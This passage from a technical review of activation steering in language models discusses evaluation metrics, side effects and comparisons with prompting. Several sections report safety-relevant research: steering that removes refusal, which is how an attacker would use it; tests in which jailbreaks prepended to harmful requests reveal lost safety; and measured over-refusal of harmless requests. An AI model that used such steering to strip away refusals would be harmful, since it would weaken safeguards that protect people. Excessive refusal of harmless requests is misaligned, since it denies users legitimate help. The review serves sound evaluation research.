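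The zero correlation may exaggerate the problem for someone testing a single model. Instruction-tuned models tended to write shorter replies with a richer vocabulary, which raised their perplexity although the replies were fluent. Such differences between models could hide a useful relationship within one model. Perplexity is still a flawed measure, because loops lower it and broken grammar raises it, so a mixture of the two can leave the average almost unchanged. *VISPA* (2026), for example, reports a perplexity of 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without, and concludes that degradation was minimal. Those two numbers alone would be weak evidence, but the paper also measures repetition and gibberish.

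These faults apply when another model measures the perplexity of text the steered model wrote. Some experiments, such as Aparin and Gaintseva's, instead measure how well the steered model predicts a fixed set of human-written passages. Loops can't lower that figure, because the passages stay the same, but it is weak evidence of what the model will write by itself.

The type-token ratio worked better because these texts failed mainly by repeating words. But even a jumble of unrelated words scores close to 1, and the ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words such as "the" recur. Steering towards simple language can also lower the ratio without harming the text, since simple writing uses a smaller vocabulary. Macocco and colleagues warn that the ratio may not detect the subtler damage that better steering methods cause.

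Measures of the behaviour that take little compute also need care. The researchers measured whether a text was about the target concept by comparing an embedding of the text with an embedding of the concept's name. Across the 48 combinations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the judge's concept score. But the carrot loop scored 0.60 and a fluent passage about carrots as a source of vitamin A scored only 0.54, so a search that maximised this score could select loops.

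### Summaries at eleven strengths

Braun and colleagues tried to steer the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries written by 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They steered with differences of means from at most about 100 pairs of texts, and usually generated 250 summaries for each setting. Steering controlled every property except toxicity, which appeared only at strengths that also ruined the text.

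The table shows how quality, rated from 0 to 1 by GPT-5 mini, changed with steering strength. Simplicity is the property that changed as intended, so the vector was evidently the one for readability. The last column is the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs.

| Strength | Faithfulness to source | Fluency | Simplicity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
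| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Fluency fell by more than half between strengths of 1 and 2. The extra strength brought no benefit, because simplicity had already reached 0.94 at a strength of 0.5, where fluency was intact. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that fluency likewise held until about 40% of the way through the range of strengths, where the target concept appeared most often, and then collapsed.

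Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage, in which the model first invents facts that suit the steering target and then repeats words associated with that target. The scores for readability steering don't follow this order. At a strength of 1.5, fluency had dropped by 0.29 and faithfulness by only 0.09. The two stages fit sentiment steering better, because a cheerful summary of bad news has to change the content and not just the wording, which is all that a simpler summary has to change.

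The researchers also counted contradictions of the source by hand, in 25 summaries for each setting.

| Model | Property | Strength −1.5 | Unsteered | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| | Readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| | Readability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Many of the individual differences are small enough to be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for sentiment, where the two models together produced 26 contradictions in 100 steered summaries and 5 in 50 unsteered ones. A fluency score would not reveal these contradictions, because a false sentence can be well written.

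Severe damage also made the measures of behaviour less reliable. Topic scores fell at a strength of 5 because the text had broken down, and above a strength of 2 the two readability classifiers gave conflicting ratings of how complex the summaries were. Past that point, a change in the behaviour score may be due more to the damage than to a change in behaviour.

The researchers also tried an adaptive version, which does not steer a token if its hidden state already lies beyond the average example of the target property. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage but also weakened control over the summaries.

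### Fluent text that has changed its meaning

Steering can change the meaning of an answer even when there is no source text for the answer to contradict. *Steering the Language Axis* tested this by steering models between English, Chinese and Spanish. Switching languages should not affect the content, so the study compared each steered reply with the same model's unsteered reply.

One study compared steered and unsteered replies using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are from the embeddings of their words. The average score was 0.864 out of 1. A language model also rated how well meaning was preserved in 800 pairs of replies, without being told which reply was steered. Its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.67 with BERTScore, because two replies can have similar embeddings and still differ in an important fact.

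Steering Qwen3.5 2B from Chinese to English gave one of the best results. In 18 successful replies, hardly any Chinese remained and there was almost no repetition, so all 18 would have passed checks for language and repetition. The judge rated the preservation of meaning at 3.22 out of 4 on average, but found the facts intact in only 13 replies, and two contradicted the unsteered reply. The sample is small, and a changed fact is not always an error, because the unsteered reply was not necessarily correct.

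A separate test used 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Easy, with Qwen3.5 2B steered from English towards Chinese. The model had to write out its reasoning and then give an answer in a valid format.

| Steering | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid final answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Moderate | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With moderate steering, 92.5% of the valid answers were correct, about the same as without steering. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from formatting, although the questions to which the model gave no valid answer may also have been harder. Strong steering produced the target behaviour every time but never a usable answer.

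The study tested steering across the full depth of the network for 20 combinations of model and language direction. In all of them, sufficiently strong steering at later layers damaged the text. The damage typically began at layers about three quarters of the way up. Some settings mainly produced repetition, while in others the next-token probability distribution first narrowed sharply. A metric that checks only the output's language can miss this damage, because one Chinese character repeated 40 times still counts as entirely Chinese.

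### What multiple-choice tests miss

The ARC-Easy experiment detected the formatting failures because the model had to write its answers. Many tests of steered models instead compare the probabilities of the answer options, so the model never writes anything. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026), a post on steering models that contain hidden backdoors, reports that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

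Multiple-choice accuracy can miss damage to generated text, partly because errors too rare to show up in a single-token test can still spoil most long answers. A model can also rank the right option first but be unable to finish a sentence about it. Macocco and colleagues add that a test of factual recognition has little to do with the usual aims of steering, such as changing a style or persona. Multiple-choice accuracy is still useful for detecting lost knowledge, but it can't replace reading what the model writes.

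### A minimal test set

The test should begin with free generation, with the steered and unsteered models answering the same prompts under the same sampling settings at every strength on the shortlist. Answers should be as long as those in real use, and some prompts should require any format that users will depend on, such as a final answer on its own line. If a token limit cuts answers off, the judge's prompt should include a warning about this so that missing endings aren't counted as faults. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) includes such a warning.

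Behaviour and fluency need separate scores, and relevance to the prompt should have a third. The fluency judge should receive only the text, without the prompt or the target behaviour, so that success at the target behaviour does not influence the fluency score. If a single number is necessary, the harmonic mean used in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* is a sensible way to combine the three scores, each from 0 to 2. The result is set to zero if any score is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0 instead of the ordinary average of 1.33. Summaries and other texts based on a source also need a check for invented facts.

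The type-token ratio or the share of distinct word pairs is enough to measure repetition if the compared texts have similar lengths, for example when only the first 100 words of each answer are used. The share of very repetitive answers is more informative than the average ratio. If a tenth of the answers are loops with a ratio of 0.1 and the rest have a normal ratio of 0.7, the average is 0.64, which looks like a mild change.

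Finally, people should read a random sample without knowing which answers came from the steered model. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected over 7,000 ratings of emotionally steered text from 190 people for *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. Human and automatic quality ratings had an average correlation of 0.776, but individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985. An automatic judge that works well on average may therefore be nearly useless for a particular behaviour, so researchers have to compare it with human ratings for each behaviour.

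The raters in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scored fluency before seeing the instruction or the target concept. The study also left out concepts such as punctuation marks, because successful steering towards them looks the same as broken text. One reader can check a sample of 100 answers, which will reveal common failures but can miss rare ones. Even if none of the 100 is broken, the true rate of broken answers could be as high as about 3%.

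## Side effects on other abilities, and the comparison with prompting

Steering can change a model in ways that aren't apparent from its answers, even when they are fluent and relevant. For example, a vector meant to reduce false statements might also make the model more willing to help with a crime, and nobody would notice this from its answers about geography. Finding such changes requires testing behaviours that the user didn't intend to alter. The results also help determine whether steering is worth using at all, since a written instruction often has a similar effect.

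### Why one vector moves several behaviours

The simplest explanation is that directions overlap. If the directions for cheerfulness and flattery have a cosine of 0.3, adding a cheerfulness vector of length 10 also moves the hidden state 3 units towards flattery. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a large overlap is unlikely to arise by chance.

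The contrasting examples can add an unintended trait to the steering vector. If the cheerful sentences also tend to praise the reader, the vector contains flattery as well as cheerfulness.

However, overlap between steering directions predicts side effects poorly. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured the effects of steering among 67 behaviours in three models, and similarity between the directions explained at most 23% of the coupling. The approximation for small edits suggests why. The side effect on a second behaviour is roughly α(g₂ · v), where g₂ is the gradient of that behaviour's score. This gradient depends on how the later layers respond, and it may not point along the second behaviour's steering vector. For example, if the two steering vectors are perpendicular, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and g₂ is (0.5, 1), steering along the first vector with strength 2 raises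 the second behaviour's score by 1. The paper also reports that a better forecasting method can rank side effects in advance and predict their sign.

Some side effects come from general damage rather than a shift in a related behaviour. Reversing the vector helps separate the two, because damage should appear in both directions while a shift should change sign. If a vector raises test accuracy by 1 point at strength 1 and lowers it by 3 points at strength −1, the shift accounts for 2 points in each direction and the damage for a 1-point loss in both. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of asymmetry in Gemma 2 2B, where some weak edits raised MMLU accuracy and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss.

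### Side effects on safety behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first called SteeringControl. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets, which also covered reasoning, sycophancy, moral judgement and political views.

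Two of the methods remove the component of the hidden states along a difference of means, and one of these then sets that component to its average over the contrasting examples instead of leaving it at zero. The third is contrastive activation addition. The other two add a direction of greatest variation, computed in one method from the activations and in the other from differences between random pairs of activations. For each method, the researchers searched for the layer and strength with the greatest effect, discarding settings that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed limit.

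They call the unintended changes entanglement and measure them by

√((Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²) / n)

where each Δ is the change on one dataset outside the steered behaviour. Changes of 0, 0, 0 and −20 points give an entanglement of 10, while four changes of 5 points give 5. Squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones, and an unintended improvement counts as much as a loss.

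Entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgement, where it exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models. It stayed below 2% for reasoning. In individual cases, social behaviours degraded by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered performance on commonsense moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

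The figure for reasoning is low partly because the limit on next-token changes had already excluded the most disruptive settings. Without that limit, entanglement often more than doubled when the researchers steered refusal or hallucination. Applying the edit only to prompts that met a condition reduced entanglement again, with little loss of effect. The condition worked less well for bias, because the prompts resembled ordinary instructions and the edit was often active when it shouldn't have been.

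The refusal results come from removing refusal, which is how an attacker would use the vector. Siu and colleagues did not test steering towards refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. Their results therefore can't show how a careful attempt to make a model safer would affect its other behaviours.

Side effects also depend as much on the vector as on its target. In Llama, contrastive activation addition and one of the variance-based methods both considerably reduced unsupported factual claims. But the variance-based vector also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while the contrastive vector increased them. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models store many concepts in overlapping patterns of activity.

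### Safety that holds until the request changes

A test of related behaviours can still miss a problem if all its prompts resemble those used to build the vector. Goyal and Daumé (2026) show this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* using over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They wanted to reduce over-refusal without making the model help with real crimes.

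They use "specificity" to mean an edit's ability to change only its target, and they test three kinds. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive. Control specificity means that a closely related behaviour survives, in this case the refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives when the input changes. To test this, they put each of 25 jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals, in front of each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 2,500 prompts.

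The researchers compared five methods on four chat models. The table gives the results before and after steering with the difference-of-means method. The examples used to build its vector included refusals of harmful requests, to make steering less likely to weaken those refusals. Another model judged which responses were safe.

| Model | Complies with harmless requests | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
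|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's safety by 4 points on plain harmful requests but by 28 points with jailbreaks, so testing only plain requests would miss most of the loss. Tests of general abilities would have missed it too, since accuracy on MMLU and school mathematics hardly changed. The exception was a vector trained directly on example answers, which lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 29 points.

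One of the five methods deals with overlap explicitly. It builds one vector for refusing harmful requests and another for refusing harmless ones, then subtracts from the second its component along the first. It removes the resulting direction, which is perpendicular to the first vector, from the hidden states. Safety on plain harmful requests barely fell in Llama 3.1 8B and rose slightly in the other models, but safety against jailbreaks fell by 25 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 9 to 12 in the others. Making two directions perpendicular evidently does not make the behaviours independent, which agrees with the weak link between similarity and side effects among the 67 behaviours.

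Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation in Qwen's hidden states. When they plotted these states along the two main axes of variation, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that encourages compliance with apparently harmless requests would then also encourage compliance with disguised harmful ones. This is plausible, though two axes show only part of a space with thousands of dimensions.

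The researchers chose the steering strength by comparing harmless and plain harmful requests, so the selection did not account for jailbreaks. They also did not test a written instruction to refuse less, which might weaken the model's defences too. The results therefore show that steering can do harm that the selection tests would miss, but not that it is the worst way to reduce over-refusal.

An alternative is to train the model to keep its other abilities under steering. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) adds random steering vectors during fine-tuning and penalises the model when its predictions differ from the original model's. Some training batches contain no vector, which helps preserve the model's abilities when it is not being steered. Unlike ordinary activation steering, this method changes the model's weights.

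### AxBench and the prompting baseline

Steering has to compete with simply asking. The benchmark that made this comparison prominent comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They tried to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B work 500 concepts per test into replies to unrelated instructions. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

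3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three scores is zero.

For prompting, the researchers had a language model write a short instruction for each concept, then put it before the user's request. For steering, they tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. The table includes two kinds of fine-tuning. LoRA trains a small addition to the weights, and LoReFT trains edits to the hidden states at four layers. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains a single steering direction.

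| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Prompting had the highest average, and its advantage grew with model size. Among the steering methods, only ReFT-r1 came close, and only in the smaller model. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it edits hidden states and leaves the original weights unchanged, so its good result is also evidence that learned edits can work well.

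AxBench's task favours prompting in one respect, because an instruction-tuned model has learned to follow requests like "mention apple trees", while a steering vector has to produce the same content without such a request. AxBench also measures side effects only on relevance and fluency.

Later methods have narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and label autoencoder features, and brought their scores close to those of LoRA. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an edit to imitate a prompt's effect on the hidden states, with a different strength at each token. The method, PSR, compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on imitating personas. Prompting remained better on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as length limits and formatting rules. These instructions were too complex for an edit along a single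 direction.

### A stronger effect at a price

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that chooses autoencoder features and their strengths from a written request. The 14 requests included ones for funny, concise or misleading answers. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions under each request and had to write out their reasoning. A judge rated behaviour and coherence out of 5.

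| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neither | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Neither | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79% |

The researchers conclude that prompting gave the best overall balance. But in the 70B model, the prompt preserved accuracy while barely changing the behaviour, raising its score by only 0.02. Steering clearly changed the behaviour but seriously reduced accuracy. Because Auto Steer supplied only one setting for each request, the comparison can't show whether a milder edit would have changed the behaviour more than the prompt did with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

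Some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting errors, since answers without the required tag counted as wrong. The damage was worst for tones that don't suit an exam. When steered to be funny, the 8B model answered only 32% of the questions correctly, with an average coherence of 1.4. Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to steering rather than to the requested tone, because prompting for the same tones did not cause similar harm. That inference is weaker where the prompt hardly changed the tone.

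### Twenty-three methods and fifteen measures

SteerScope, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, measures side effects much more broadly. It covers 23 methods, including two forms of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method could use 72 pairs of example answers for each of 500 concepts. To save computation, the team ran the more demanding tests on 50 concepts, and trained and tested full fine-tuning on only 20.

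One of the 15 measures is how clearly the concept appears in the answers. Eleven measure side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three cover transfer to other languages, the number of examples needed and how much the result depends on which examples the researchers pick.

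Yang and colleagues combine the side effects by dividing the loss on each measure by the length of its scale and averaging the eleven results. A composite of 0.10 therefore means an average loss of 10% of the scale. The best steering method on the usual AxBench measures was a version of PSR that edits every layer. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

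Every steering method that had a stronger effect than the better form of prompting also had greater side effects. PSR made the model express the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it also did more damage, so the choice between them depends on how much the extra effect is worth. On a separate set of English prompts given to the 9B model, PSR raised concept expression by 1.41 and lowered relevance by 0.20, while prompting raised expression by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04.

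The result doesn't depend much on weighting all eleven side effects equally. The team drew a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them, for either model, no other method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

An average can still hide a change that matters to a particular user. If one measure falls by its whole range and the other ten stay the same, the composite is only 0.09, lower than PSR's. A gain on one measure can also cancel a loss on another, so a model that became 10 points better at mathematics and 10 points more likely to help with crimes would show no change in the composite. SteeringSafety avoids this cancellation by squaring the changes.

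Methods that learn the edit by gradient descent generally had better trade-offs than methods without such training, such as averaged directions and autoencoder features. This is expected, because only training optimises the edit for its effect on the answers. But several learned methods need more examples. Difference of means kept a relatively large share of its modest effect with a few examples, while PSR and ReFT-r1 needed more to approach their full effect. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, PSR's overall score improved less than prompting's in both models, and prompting needs no examples.

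The judge model is another source of uncertainty. SteerScope uses AxBench's judge model and scoring prompts, and in AxBench's check the judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.58. People agreed with one another about as well (0.57), which suggests that the scores are somewhat subjective whether a person or a model assigns them. Large differences averaged over thousands of answers are still informative, but small ones are less reliable.

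### What a single fixed layer leaves untested

SteerScope applies every single-layer method at layer 20, which is 48% of the way through the 9B model but 77% of the way through the 2B model. Yang and colleagues chose layer 20 because earlier work on three of the methods had used it. They varied the strength but not the layer, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the single-layer methods work at their best layers, or whether their ranking would stay the same there.

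AxBench suggests that the choice of layer matters. In the 2B model, the difference of means scored 0.30 at layer 10 and 0.18 at layer 20. The two tests used different concepts, but prompting scored about the same on both, so the layer probably explains most of the gap.

SteerScope's two versions of PSR also suggest that editing several layers works better than editing one late layer. In the 2B model, on English prompts, the version that edits every layer raised concept expression by 1.31 points and lowered fluency by 0.07. The version that edits only layer 20, a late layer in this model, raised concept expression by 0.78 and lowered fluency by 0.38. In the 9B model, where layer 20 is near the middle, the two versions were much closer, with gains of 1.41 and 1.22 and fluency losses of 0.10 and 0.14. Model size could also explain part of this difference. Still, part of the advantage of learned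 methods over averaged directions comes from editing several layers instead of one late layer, as LoReFT and PSR's better version both do.

Difference-of-means steering would probably not match prompting even at a better layer, because its best AxBench score in each model was less than half of prompting's. The choice of layer could matter more for ReFT-r1, which scored 0.63 at layer 10 of the smaller model, compared with 0.70 for prompting.

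### Side effects in other languages

Yang and colleagues also gave the steered models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using the strength that had worked best in English. The table shows changes from the unsteered 2B model on the scale from 0 to 2. Each pair gives the change in English, then the average change in the other languages. The last column shows how much of the gain in overall score remained in the other languages.

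| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 | 100% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 | 92% |
| LoRA | 1.08, 1.12 | 0.30, 0.47 | 0.03, 0.06 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68, 0.67 | 0.32, 0.56 | 0.21, 0.40 | 66% |
| Difference of means | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 | 46% |

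Steering with the difference of means expressed the concept just as strongly in the other languages as in English, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled. Among the 13 methods with a large enough effect in English to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency. Counting only mentions of the concept would have made the transfer look nearly perfect.

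Prompting also lost more relevance outside English, though its loss in English was much smaller. In the 9B model, the difference of means kept 88% of its overall gain, so averaged directions don't always transfer poorly. The better result could come from the larger model, the relatively earlier layer or both. Choosing a separate strength for each language might also reduce the damage, but the benchmark kept it fixed to test how well each setting transferred.

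### When steering is worth its cost

A written instruction is the sensible first choice for adding content to an answer, unless the user has a specific reason to use steering. It requires no access to the model's internals, and evidence from AxBench, SteerScope, and Macocco and colleagues shows that it usually does less harm than steering for the same effect.

Steering can be a good choice when prompting doesn't work. In Zhu and Zhu's experiments, a brief steering edit was better than an instruction at producing plain-text answers, which the model didn't usually give. Steering also removed toxicity better than instructions did in Macocco and colleagues' tests, with an uncertain loss of quality. Learned gates can also outperform instructions when someone wants both a particular language and a particular behaviour.

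A user can also adjust the strength of steering in small steps, even if equal steps don't have equal effects. A prompt can ask for "slightly" or "very" cheerful answers, but the effect of those words depends on the model. A numerical strength helps someone who wants the largest effect that keeps damage to other abilities within a limit, or who needs a stronger effect than any prompt has produced.

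Sprejer and colleagues got the strongest behaviour in the 8B model by combining steering with prompting, which also gave higher accuracy than steering alone. In the 70B model, the combination had a weaker effect than steering alone but did less damage. Milder steering with a prompt would be worth testing before strong steering without one.

### Comparing whole curves

A comparison at one strength can favour almost any method. Suppose two methods have the following effects and side effects at three strengths each:

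| Strength | Method A: effect | Side effects | Method B: effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| High | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.12 |

Method A has fewer side effects at an effect of 0.8 (0.06, compared with about 0.08 for method B), but method B has fewer at an effect of 1.0 (about 0.10, compared with 0.20 for method A). Testing only at high strength would make method B look better overall, because it has more effect and fewer side effects there. Plotting effect against side effects for every strength shows where the two curves cross.

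Methods should be compared at equal effect or equal damage, not at equal α, and each method needs its own search over layers and strengths. The same plot should include prompting, ideally as several points from weaker and stronger instructions, because a single weak prompt is too easy to beat. Plotting the most important side effects separately also helps, because a gain in fluency doesn't make up for a loss of safety if the user can't accept any such loss.

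Once a user has picked a point on the curve, they should keep its layer and strength fixed for the final tests. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with contrastive activation addition on questions about hallucination. In Llama 2 7B Chat, steering raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.59 to 0.78, but it fell to 0.67 when the prompt also assigned the model a role, as many applications do.
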